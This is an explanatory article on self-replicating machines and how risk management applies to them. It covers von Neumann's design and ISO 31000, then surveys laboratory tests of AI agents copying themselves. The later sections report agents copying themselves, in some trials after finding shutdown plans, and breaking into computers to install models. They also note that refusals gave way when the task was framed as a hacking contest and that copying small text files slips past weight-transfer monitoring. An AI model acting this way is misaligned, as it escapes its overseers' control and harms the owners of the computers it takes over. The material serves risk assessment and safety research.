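# Self-replicating machines: managing the risk, owning the copies, and where current rules fall short

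## What self-replicating machines are and what risk management assumes

A self-replicating machine is a physical or software system that produces working copies of itself, with varying amounts of outside help. A copy is a machine or running program that another of its kind has produced. People have speculated about such machines since the seventeenth century, but the theory dates from the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what one would have to contain. Programmers have since written software that copies itself from computer to computer, and engineers have built small robots that assemble more robots from ready-made modules. Nobody has yet built a machine that makes a whole copy of itself from raw materials.

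Most machines are built because somebody ordered one. The rules on their safety, their ownership and the damage they cause developed around that fact, and so did risk managers' habits. A machine that copies itself may undermine some of those rules but not others. Working out which ones requires understanding how self-replication works and what risk managers normally assume about a machine.

### Von Neumann's scheme

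In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann described a machine that can build others no simpler than itself. He was addressing an apparent limit on what machines can make. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and rules for assembling it, so it seems that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as a machine tool does when it makes parts. Living organisms don't have this limit, since their offspring are as complicated as they are and, over evolutionary time, become more so.

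The machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts. A version from 1948 had eight kinds: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a tool that welds and a tool that cuts. The machine tests whatever bumps into it to find out what it has caught (a girder, for instance, does not pass on a signal). Its working parts are these:

- A, the constructor. Given the instructions for any machine X, written φ(X), it builds X out of the loose parts and uses up the instructions as it goes.
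- B, the copier. Given any set of instructions, it uses them up and produces two identical sets.
- C, the controller. It switches A and B on in the right order, fastens the finished pieces together and cuts them loose. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, likens it to an operating system.

The instructions themselves are a chain of parts that encodes, in binary, the steps for building something. Now give the machine the instructions for A + B + C, that is, for itself. C starts B, which turns the one set of instructions into two. C then starts A, which follows one set, destroys it in the process and leaves a new A + B + C. Last, C ties the remaining set to the new machine and releases it. In symbols:

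(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) and (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The original has built a successor that can reproduce, but it has given away its only instructions and cannot reproduce again. Von Neumann's editor, Arthur Burks, pointed out that the original could keep a set if B made three instead of two. The number of machines able to reproduce would then double each round, reaching 1,024 after ten rounds, instead of staying at one. The order of the steps matters much less. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a variant that builds first and copies the instructions afterwards.

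Von Neumann's design uses the instructions twice so that they don't have to describe themselves. If the constructor had to build everything in the copy, including the instructions, the instructions would have to contain a description of themselves, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's instructions describe only the machinery. The constructor follows them to build it, and the copier duplicates them without interpreting them. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early designs, identifies this double use as the fundamental feature of the scheme.

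Von Neumann thought a machine could instead inspect itself and copy what it finds, but that this would be harder. A machine's parts connect in every direction, so it is hard to track which ones have been inspected, whereas a chain has a beginning and an end. He also thought his argument was not circular, because he had defined A, B and C to work for any X and only afterwards chose X to be the machine itself.

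Because the instructions are separate from the machinery, a copy can differ from the machine that an inspector examined and still reproduce. A random change in A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly, while a change in the instructions shows up in the next generation. If the change is in the part that describes A, B or C, that generation cannot reproduce. But the instructions may also describe an extra device D that does other work, and a change there passes to all later copies without stopping reproduction.

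When von Neumann died in 1957, he had designed in detail only an abstract version, a pattern that reproduces on a grid of squares. The first working computer implementation, with some simplifications, appeared in 1995. His physical machine remained a sketch that ignored fuel and energy, had no way of repairing itself, and assumed that all its parts would be supplied.

### Closure and supplied parts

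The assumption of ready-made parts bothered von Neumann, who warned that if one defines the parts too generously, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". A robot that clips together two finished halves of a robot has made a copy of a sort, but the factory that made the halves did most of the manufacturing.

Closure is the share of the parts, energy and instructions needed for a copy that the machine supplies itself. A supplied part is a component, such as a motor or a chip, that the machine cannot make and must receive from outside. In 1967, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the term *Rahmen* (frame) for everything in its surroundings that a self-replicating system depends on, including raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts and tools. A machine that needs a simpler frame is more autonomous. According to *More Recent Developments*, a survey of the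 field up to about 2020, Zuse hoped to simplify the frame by standardising parts, but suggested keeping the information and control outside the machine. He conceded that people might then doubt whether the system was really self-replicating.

Full closure requires a machine to make every one of its own parts. This is hard because of what the computer scientist Michael Arbib called the fixed point problem of components. If the machine lacks a tool for making a part, the designer can add the tool, but then the machine must also be able to make the tool's parts. Designers often stop at some point and buy the difficult parts instead. A 1980 NASA study of a self-growing factory on the Moon, for example, suggested that it might be practical to ship the computer chips from Earth.

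A single percentage for closure can mislead. A machine could make 99 per cent of its own weight and still be unable to copy itself because it lacks one chip. For risk management, which part is missing may matter more than the percentage, because whoever controls the supply of that part can limit the number of copies.

### What exists and what does not

Self-replicating software has existed for decades. A worm is a program that spreads through a network by installing itself on one computer after another without human control. Robert Morris's worm of November 1988 was one of the first to cause widespread damage over the internet. A worm needs very little of von Neumann's apparatus, because any computer can already copy a file and run it. The worm contains only the instructions and uses the computer as a supplied part that is already running.

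Some newer software can do more than follow a fixed routine. A trained AI model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Some companies keep their weights private, but anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that let it carry out a task in many steps. One such task is copying the model's weights to another computer and starting the model there.

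Agents have copied themselves in laboratories. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes tests at Fudan University in Shanghai in which 11 of 32 models did so when researchers gave them prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Zhou and Freeman (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, found in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that the stronger models they tried could complete the whole process in simplified tests. One test left a debugging port open with no authentication, so its results are an upper bound. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes the researchers as cautioning, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

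Hardware lags well behind. In 2003 and 2005, research teams reported robots that copy themselves from programmable modules, but the modules were ready-made and the robots needed specially prepared surroundings. 3D printers can make many robot parts, but at the time of the survey in *More Recent Developments*, none could print a complete robot, including its electronics, motors and power source, without help. Alex Ellery, who designs replicators for the Moon, considers printing motors a key hurdle but sees no fundamental obstacle to self-replication.

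Two machines that people commonly associate with self-replication do not exist. One is the molecular assembler, a microscopic device that would build things, including more assemblers, molecule by molecule. The other is a factory that would need only raw materials and sunlight from outside. NASA did not take its 1980 project forward.

### The ISO 31000 cycle

*Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, is a general reference for managing risk from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. It offers guidance for any organisation and any type of risk, and it cannot be used for certification. ISO last confirmed it in 2023 and has a third edition in draft.

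ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good surprises as well as bad ones. A company managing the risks of an ordinary machine, such as the 40 welding robots in a car factory, starts by setting its risk criteria. These define how much risk it is willing to take and how it will measure that risk.

Next, the company identifies what might happen, such as an arm striking a worker or a spark starting a fire. It then analyses each event by estimating how likely it is, how bad the consequences would be and how well the existing safeguards work. Suppose the engineers estimate that each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in a given year. With forty robots, the company would expect an average of 0.04 serious injuries a year, or one every 25 years. To evaluate the risk, it compares that figure with its criteria and decides whether to leave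 things as they are, study the matter further or act.

If the company acts, it can treat the risk by giving up the activity, removing the source of the danger, making an accident less likely (with a fence) or less harmful (with a slower arm), sharing the cost through insurance, or keeping the risk by an informed decision. ISO also allows for taking more risk to pursue an opportunity. The company then monitors the result, because a treatment may not work as intended and may bring risks of its own. Each risk should have an owner who has the authority to manage it and is accountable for doing so. Although the steps are listed in sequence, ISO stresses that in practice people repeat them many times.

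### Four assumptions

The sum above worked because somebody could walk through the factory and count 40 robots. Assessments of machines usually rest on four assumptions of this kind:

- Someone knows how many units there are. Without that number, an estimate of the risk from one unit does not yield an estimate of the total.
- Each unit has a maker, who designed and tested it and who can answer for its defects.
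- Each unit stays where its owner put it, so that the assessor can find out who works nearby, what else could go wrong there and which country's law applies.
- Someone can switch it off. Other safeguards may fail, and this is the one that people fall back on.

ISO 31000 does not state any of these assumptions. It advises an organisation to identify risks "whether or not their sources are under its control". It notes that consequences can escalate through cascading and cumulative effects, and it lists volatility, connectivity and time-related factors among the things to analyse. A risk manager could take a self-replicating machine through the whole cycle without departing from the guidance. The assumptions come from the information people feed into the cycle: the inventory, the manufacturer's name on the plate, the site plan and the location of the emergency stop.

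So risk management seems to have some room for self-replicating machines, at least in its most general standard. More specific rules may not fit them as well, because a law or safety standard often has to specify who must do what to which unit. Ordinary products don't fully meet the assumptions either. Cars move about, and manufacturers can't switch off a faulty toaster from a distance. But a toaster's manufacturer usually knows how many it made, and toasters don't make copies of themselves.

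### Two invented examples

Two invented examples, one physical and one software, illustrate the assumptions. Their figures are round numbers to keep the calculations simple.

The *robot cell* is a factory workstation with robot arms and machine tools. It builds a complete, working copy of itself in 60 days from metal stock and purchased motors and controllers. The copy can do the same if it has floor space, electricity and another delivery of parts. The cell's closure is well above that of a robot that snaps modules together, because the cell cuts and assembles its own metal structure. Its supplied parts are the motors and controllers, which it cannot make.

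The *copying agent* is an AI agent that runs on an open-weight model. It can install itself on another computer by transferring the model's weights and the software that connects them to tools, then starting the new copy. The number of copies doubles every 5 days. This figure is invented, but its order of magnitude is realistic, since Zhou and Freeman suggest a doubling time "of days" for a future replicator that spreads across cheap household devices. Nobody has measured such a doubling time outside a laboratory.

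The agent carries all its own instructions but doesn't make any of its hardware. Instead of motors, it needs computers with enough memory to run the model. Many such computers already exist, and most belong to people who have never heard of the agent. Its weights are also public, so even if someone found and deleted every running copy, anyone could download the weights and start again.

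## Deciding whether a machine counts as self-replicating

A risk manager first has to decide whether a machine is self-replicating, and its makers' description is not a reliable guide. A Chinese company advertises a factory where "robots build robots", although no robot there builds another by itself. A British university team calls its 3D printer self-replicating, although people have to assemble the copies.

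Freitas and Merkle drew up a detailed classification in 2003 and 2004. It divides manufacturing systems, meaning any physical systems that make other physical systems, into three classes: those that make only other products, like most of today's factories; those that make only copies of themselves, like viruses; and those that can do both, as Freitas and Merkle expect future factories to do. They then list 137 properties in which replicators can differ, grouped under headings such as control, information, parts, energy and evolvability, which give more than 10^70 possible combinations.

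Few risk managers would work through 137 properties. Five questions cover most of what they need:

1. Who makes the parts?
2. Where do energy and materials come from?
3. Who decides to make a copy?
4. Can the copy make a further copy?
5. Can copies differ from the original and pass the difference on?

### What the answers tell a risk manager

Freitas and Merkle call supplied parts "vitamins", after the compounds that an organism needs but cannot make. They consider using such parts legitimate, since nearly all known replicators, including humans, depend on some. In their view, artificial replicators that do without them are probably unnecessary and "quite possibly a threat to public safety". *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes *assisted* self-replication, in which people or other machines do some of the work, from *autotrophic* (self-feeding) self-replication, in which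 a machine copies itself from raw materials without help.

The energy and materials available to a machine depend on where it is. Freitas and Merkle suggest measuring how well a place suits a replicator by dividing a part's share of the surroundings by its share of the machine. If a part makes up 1 per cent of the surroundings and 10 per cent of the machine, the result is 0.1. They also endorse Adams and Lipson's proposal to treat self-replication as a relation between a system and its environment. This involves comparing how many such systems a place would later contain if it had one now and if it had none. A computer worm replicates on a network of vulnerable computers but not on one where every computer has the relevant security update. An assessment should therefore name the place as well as the machine.

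Freitas and Merkle list several separate properties of the decision to make a copy. One is where control is located. In what they call a broadcast architecture, the machines carry no blueprints and follow instructions sent from outside, so copying stops when the broadcast stops. Another is how many controllers there are and whether any one of them can take over completely. They think a single, central controller is probably safer, although local control is more robust. A third is how much of the control is human rather than automatic.

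These properties can vary independently. A machine that carries its own blueprints may still need a person to start each copy, and a machine without blueprints may receive them from an unattended computer. For estimating how many copies there will be, whether a person must start each one matters more than where the blueprints are kept. In the robot cell example, a production manager might order each new cell, which would give the company a record of them all. The controller might instead start a new cell whenever it has parts in stock, in which case the number of cells would depend on deliveries.

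Freitas and Merkle call the fourth question the "fertility test". If a machine makes ten copies that cannot reproduce, there are 11 machines in total, but if each copy can make ten more, there are 111 after the next round.

The fifth question is about evolution, which requires multiplication, heredity and some variation in what the copies inherit. Freitas and Merkle want designers to prevent it, because machines that evolve may develop abilities that nobody planned. Copying the instructions exactly may not be enough to prevent evolution. They quote Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, who warns that a robot arm with a construction error might build arms with the same error from an unchanged blueprint. In the robot cell, a bent guide rail might produce a slightly crooked frame, and the cell built on that frame might cut crooked frames too. An inspector who checked only that every cell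 ran identical software would miss the fault.

### Six systems compared

Freitas and Merkle's classification covers only machines whose parts move through space, so it leaves out software. The five questions still make sense for software because they concern inputs and decisions rather than movement.

| System | Who makes the parts? | Where do energy and materials come from? | Who decides to make a copy? | Can the copy make another? | Can differences pass on? |
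|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepRap 3D printer | The printer makes about half, not counting fasteners; suppliers make the rest | The user provides plastic and electricity | The user | Yes, if a person assembles it | Yes, when users change the shared designs |
| MIT modular robots | People | People feed in modules and connect power | A central program, for a task that people set | In principle; MIT has shown only one generation | Unlikely, since the plans stay on a central computer |
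| Xenobots | Frogs' bodies make the cells | The cells power themselves; researchers supply loose cells | Nobody; copying happens when loose cells are present | Copies have similar abilities but need more loose cells | Unclear; the DNA stays the same |
| UBTECH's robot factory | The factory and its suppliers | Ordinary industrial supplies | The company | No, not by itself | Only if engineers change the design |
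| Classic worm | The worm carries its code; other people made the computers | The computers it infects | Its code, after somebody releases it | Yes | Only if an altered file still runs |
| AI agent that installs its own weights | The agent carries its weights and program; other people made the computers | Any computer it can use | A person or the agent | Probably | Yes, if the agent's files change |

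RepRap depends on people by design. Its inventor, Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath, modelled it on the relationship between flowers and insects. The printer makes a kit of parts, people assemble the parts into another printer, and in return they get a machine that prints useful goods. The first copy was running in May 2008 and began by printing a belt tensioner for itself in about 20 minutes.

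Jones and colleagues report that the printer makes 48 per cent of its parts by number, or 13 per cent counting nuts, bolts and washers. Edward Sells's doctoral thesis, *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), lists motors, cable, a heating element and some of the electronics among the parts that the printer is unlikely to make until the far future. People also prevent errors from building up over the generations by measuring each new printer with callipers and adjusting it until it is as accurate as its parent.

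The project had four printers at the start of 2008. Two and a half years later, it estimated that about 4,500 machines had descended from them. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many of these were true copies and how many were related printers that cannot make their own parts. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) gives a reason why the printers didn't multiply without limit: "Almost nobody is replicating." Owners were busy keeping their printers working and printing the things they had wanted a printer for.

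The robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) look like inchworms and assemble structures from cube-shaped blocks called voxels. Some voxels contain electronics, and the robots are designed to combine these with motorised joints and grippers to make more robots. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which a central computer works out the building sequence and gives each robot one task at a time. Despite that title, the robots could not reproduce because their magnetic joints were too weak, as *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, 2024) explains.

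Their own version replaced the magnets with solder joints, each of which takes about six minutes to melt and set. One robot then assembled a second, which helped finish the job by moving within the builder's reach. A person handed over the modules one at a time. The two robots then built a small beam together but did not build a third robot. Gershenfeld had told MIT News in 2022 that a fully autonomous version was "still years away".

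Xenobots, small clusters of living frog cells that researchers shape to move about in a dish, raise the question of whether a self-replicating thing is a machine at all. *Mind the matter* describes how, when they come across loose stem cells, they replicate into active organisms of similar form and ability. In Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues' *Biological Robots*, Kriegman calls them self-replicating robots, while Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" because it is not a technical term. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* points out that the same frog genome can produce either a tadpole or a xenobot, depending on the cells' surroundings. Comparing the DNA of parent and copy would therefore not show what makes either of them a xenobot.

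The factory belongs to UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, and began production in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. It can make 10,000 robots a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026). *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the robots help with manufacturing, testing and storage, while digital systems built by Siemens manage production. In Freitas and Merkle's terms, this is still a factory that makes other products, because it makes robots and not factories. Its capacity of one robot every ten minutes doesn't rise with each robot it makes. That could change if the company used its robots to build and staff more factories, but the company would still decide whether to do so.

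Of the six, the worm and the AI agent need the least from people once they are running. The evidence for the agent comes largely from the Fudan University tests. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI system to create "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functions. The system has to gain access to a second computer before it can install itself there. In the main test, the researchers told it to make the copy. In another, it came across plans to shut it down while working on an unrelated task, and in some trials it copied itself without being told to.

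Pan and colleagues stress that such a copy could copy itself again, but their criterion for success did not require it to. The copy only had to be running and answer a greeting, so one that did both but could not reproduce would have passed.

### What "self" means for an AI agent

What counts as a copy is fairly clear for a 3D printer but less clear for an AI agent. At least three of an agent's components could be called the agent itself, and they differ in size, in who controls them and in how easily they change.

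The weights are the most obvious candidate, because they determine most of what the agent can do. But the agent cannot act without the program that connects the model to its tools. Pan and colleagues therefore count a copy only if both the weights and the program are the system's own. They contrast this with earlier tests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which a model had to install a different model, Mistral-7B. Installing it requires similar skills but does not copy the system that did the installing.

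The third candidate is a handful of text files. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, became popular in early 2026. Its users can all run the same program, and many rent the same models over the internet. The text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. They describe the agent's personality and goals and store its memories. An agent that copies these files to another computer and starts a new agent from them is a *personality self-replicator*.

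Suppose a user asks an agent to copy itself. The agent uses the user's cloud account to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw, transfers its own text files and starts the program. There are now two agents with the same goals and memories, even though the model's weights have not moved.

If a company forbids its AI systems to transfer their own weights without permission, an agent that uses a rented model could still start a thousand copies of itself without breaking the rule, because it has no weights to transfer. Monitoring for large transfers would also miss the copying, because the agent only has to send text files. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, those files would take less than a twentieth of a second to send. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte and would take about nine days to send over the same connection.

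Pan and colleagues deliberately exclude agents that run on a rented model. They argue that if the provider switches the model off, the original and the copy both stop, so the copy isn't really separate. This is a fair point about an agent that depends on a single provider, but an agent's files can work with more than one model, and some of those models are open-weight. Freitas and Merkle's approach seems more useful. They would treat the model as a supplied part, and a machine that needs a supplied part can still be self-replicating.

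Text files also raise a concern about inheritance. A copy of the weights is normally exact, but text files change as the agent records what it has done. A copy made on Friday may therefore differ from one made on Monday, and each will pass on its own version. Freitas and Merkle thought replicators became less safe as they gathered information from more sources, passed more versatile memories to their offspring and exchanged instructions with other kinds of replicator. They had hardware in mind, but an agent that reads the web, keeps a diary and swaps files with other agents does all of these things.

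A rule based on the result would be better. A company could require permission to start a new agent that can keep running without the original, no matter which files the original copies. The drawback is that ordinary cloud software starts extra instances of itself whenever demand rises, so the company would need to give standing permission for that.

### Whether self-replication is the right test

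All this effort over definitions assumes that self-replication is worth singling out. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk*, a short essay from an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, argues that it isn't. The essay compares two versions of an imagined nanofactory, a machine that would build products from molecules:

- Machine 1 takes in canisters of acetylene, turns the gas into tiny standard blocks and assembles the blocks into products.
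- Machine 2 takes in cassettes of finished blocks and only does the assembly, perhaps a tenth of what machine 1 does.

Machine 2 would be fairly easy to make self-replicating, because a device that only assembles blocks could probably be made of blocks. Machine 1 would need perhaps 100 times as much machinery to build its own block-making equipment as well. Yet the two machines can make the same range of products, and machine 1 can make a machine 2. A hostile government that wanted to develop nanotechnology and could steal one of them would choose machine 1, even though it cannot copy itself. The essay concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse.

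The example shows that a machine's ability to copy itself is a poor measure of its potential for abuse. It is less convincing on accidents. Machine 2 can't run out of control because somebody has to make the cassettes it needs. That is a reason to ask who makes the parts, but it doesn't make copying irrelevant. If cassettes were available everywhere, machine 2 would be the one to worry about. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, reasons similarly about the MIT robots in Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*. He says runaway replication wouldn't be an issue because people have to build the parts.

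Computers, unlike cassettes, are everywhere. The Morris worm could do far less than most of the software on the machines it infected, and it did its damage by copying itself. A test that ignored replication would have rated it a minor program.

Pan and colleagues take the opposite view from Foresight. They describe self-replication without human help as one of the few "red lines" for advanced AI, mainly because a separate copy survives when somebody shuts down the original and may make more copies. They also note that leading AI companies place self-replication at the highest level of risk in their threat models.

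That is a good reason to treat unaided copying differently from other abilities, but the researchers' results also show its limits as a warning sign. One of the systems that succeeded used a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, and even the strongest models they tested ranked well below the leading ones of the time. If such modest systems can already copy themselves, that ability can't be enough to make a system catastrophic. The researchers also gave each system the credentials for the second computer. Outside the experiment, a system would have to find computers for itself, and that may be the harder part.

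Self-replication seems to be a bad way to rank machines by danger, but it is useful for finding the ones that need a different kind of assessment. The ordinary method, which multiplies the risk from one unit by the number of units, fails when nobody controls that number. This happens when copies can make further copies, no person has to approve each one, and the machine can get what it needs without anyone's consent. If any of these conditions is missing, somebody can still limit the population. RepRap needs a willing owner, the MIT robots and xenobots need people to supply them, and UBTECH's robots cannot reproduce by themselves. A worm meets all three conditions on a vulnerable network. The copying agent meets them wherever it can break into computers or pay for them, and the robot cell would meet them if its controller could order motors and rent floor space without a manager's approval.

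## Testing whether an AI system can copy itself

The example assumes that the copying agent can install itself on other people's computers. Researchers have been testing since 2023 whether real AI systems can do this. News reports usually reduce a test to one success rate, but that rate depends heavily on how much of the work the researchers did in advance. In some of the best-known results, the system installed a different model instead of copying itself.

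### Component tests and complete runs

Autonomous replication means an AI system obtains computers, installs itself on them and continues to run without human help. A component test splits this process into tasks and gives the system one at a time, with the earlier steps already done. An end-to-end test gives the system a goal and leaves it to complete the whole process in one run.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a large set of component tests in 2025. To design AISI's *RepliBench*, the institute used a form of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an outcome and works backwards through everything that must happen first. It arrived at four abilities:

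- Obtaining weights: the system gets a copy of its own weights out of the place where its developer keeps them.
- Obtaining resources: it acquires money or computers.
- Replicating onto computers: it installs and starts the copy.
- Persistence: it keeps its access to the new computers and avoids coming back under human control.

AISI reasons that a model that can't do all of these things probably can't replicate autonomously, so failing a component test is some evidence of safety. AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes every component test can do the whole job. If an agent succeeds at each of four steps 80 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete all four in only 41 per cent of runs. The true figure could be higher, because an agent may notice a failure and try again, or lower, because a long run gives it more chances to lose track of something it found earlier.

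An end-to-end test avoids this guesswork. One success proves that the system can complete the process under the test conditions, though it provides no evidence about any step the researchers did for the system. A failure proves much less, particularly when there are few trials. A system with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail ten trials in a row about 35 per cent of the time. A result recorded only as a failure also doesn't show which step went wrong, so some researchers record which milestones the system reached.

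### The tests of 2023 to 2025

METR, a non-profit organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, ran an early set of component tests. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four agents from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each agent 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system. Harder ones included installing an open-weight model on a rented server and obtaining a volunteer's university login by email, with the researchers intercepting the messages. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email task, one agent spent its effort researching a different person with the volunteer's name.

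METR had chosen tasks it thought were easier than autonomous replication, so it concluded that these agents were far from capable of replicating. It didn't extend that conclusion to the underlying models, because better software around the same model, or some further training, might produce a much more capable agent. METR warned that its tests could not rule out replication by agents in the near future.

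Two studies at Fudan University soon gave some support to this warning. In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own leading models on component tasks of self-replication and rated the risk as minimal. The Fudan team used weaker models but tested the whole process. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) built one agent on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and another on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both open-weight models. In ten trials per agent, they told it to replicate itself on the device where it was already running. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine trials and the Llama agent in five, and neither refused in any trial.

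In some failed trials, the Llama agent started a dummy server and treated it as the new copy's model. In another, an agent suspected two programs were in conflict and shut down the one running its own model. The researchers also told both agents to make a copy and instruct it to make another, and each succeeded at least once.

The easiest version of the task is for an AI system to copy files on a machine it already controls. A forum critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, pointed out that the agents copied their weights and software and adapted to errors, but did not meet METR's threshold. METR's definition also requires a system to make money and use it, or other resources, to obtain computing power.

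The second Fudan study, in which 11 of 32 systems copied themselves, was a harder test. The copy had to run in a separate container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like another computer, and the researchers left some necessary software off the list of requirements so that the agent would have to notice it was missing and install it. Pan and colleagues tested each system ten times, with a limit of two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the smaller ones. The best two systems, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B, each succeeded seven times, and one built on Qwen2.5 14B succeeded three times. Systems with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to succeed more often (a correlation of about 0.69). Twenty-one systems never succeeded, but ten trials are too few to show that they can't.

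Pan and colleagues think these models succeeded where stronger ones had apparently failed because the earlier tests did not bring out everything the stronger models could do. Their own agent software makes the model explain its situation, list what is missing and plan three steps ahead. They couldn't check this explanation because the companies had published too little about the software used in their tests. The tasks also differed. OpenAI's included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, while the Fudan agents received the credentials for their new container. Still, the comparison weakens the case for treating a failed component test as reassurance, because the failure may come from the software around the model, which somebody else can improve.

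RepliBench, which AISI published soon afterwards, has 20 families of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of them, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest variants. The scoring is generous, because a model passes a task if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt is equally likely to succeed, a model can score 50 per cent with a success rate of only about 7 per cent per attempt. This scoring is reasonable for detecting early signs of an ability, but it is a poor guide to how reliably a model would perform.

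The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity document, and they had trouble setting up copies that would keep running. AISI expected that better image generation would soon help with the identity check.

### Breaking in before copying

All the end-to-end tests so far had given the agent access to the computer it was to copy itself onto. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, removed that help. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, required the agent to break into a second computer and then install a model and its agent software there. The researchers counted a run as a success if the newly installed model answered requests. These are their results on the first target:

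| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
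| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

News reports concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate, which was for installing a different model, not for copying itself. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so an agent running on Opus can't copy them. The researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, instead. A successful run left one Opus agent and one new Qwen agent.

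Any further copying would depend on Qwen. When it ran the process itself, it succeeded in 19 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. The researchers then used its successful copies to attack a second target, which worked in 9 per cent of runs (10 of 114), and used the successful copies from that stage to attack a third, which worked in 6 per cent (6 of 94). Each later stage began from a saved snapshot of a working copy, so these figures are the chances of completing the next step, not the whole chain. Estimates of how fast such agents would multiply should start from these rates, not from 81 per cent.

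Excluding refusals gives a better measure of ability, while including them gives a better idea of what would happen if someone simply asked. But refusals varied by target, with Qwen3.5-122B refusing 62 per cent of the time on the first, never on the second and 78 per cent on the third. Describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation could get past a refusal.

The most common objection to the study is that the researchers made the targets vulnerable on purpose, which Air and colleagues acknowledge. Each target had a single, easily exploited weakness, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. The targets had none of the defences a company would normally have, and each application stored login details for the computer it ran on, which real applications rarely do. The researchers reply that AI systems are getting better at breaking into computers anyway, and that the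 study's main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in.

The milestones partly support that reply. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. Breaking in was easy for both models, so almost all of the improvement came from transferring and starting the new model. The easy targets therefore don't explain the improvement, although they do prevent the success rates from being applied to well-defended computers.

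Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports several experts' doubts about the study. One interviewee, Casanova-Mazet, also singles out the trajectory as "genuinely new". OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so even the best of these results probably understate what current systems could do in the same test.

Air and colleagues also ran a demonstration on four rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B in Canada. It broke into the American computer, installed its own weights and software there, and started the copy. That copy did the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped it. But they had set up each computer to point to the next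 target, and a single demonstration doesn't show how often such a chain would fail.

The computers in these tests needed powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which most servers on the internet lack, and space for up to 119 gigabytes of weights. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into, but they did not test whether an agent could do this.

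### What AI adds to a worm

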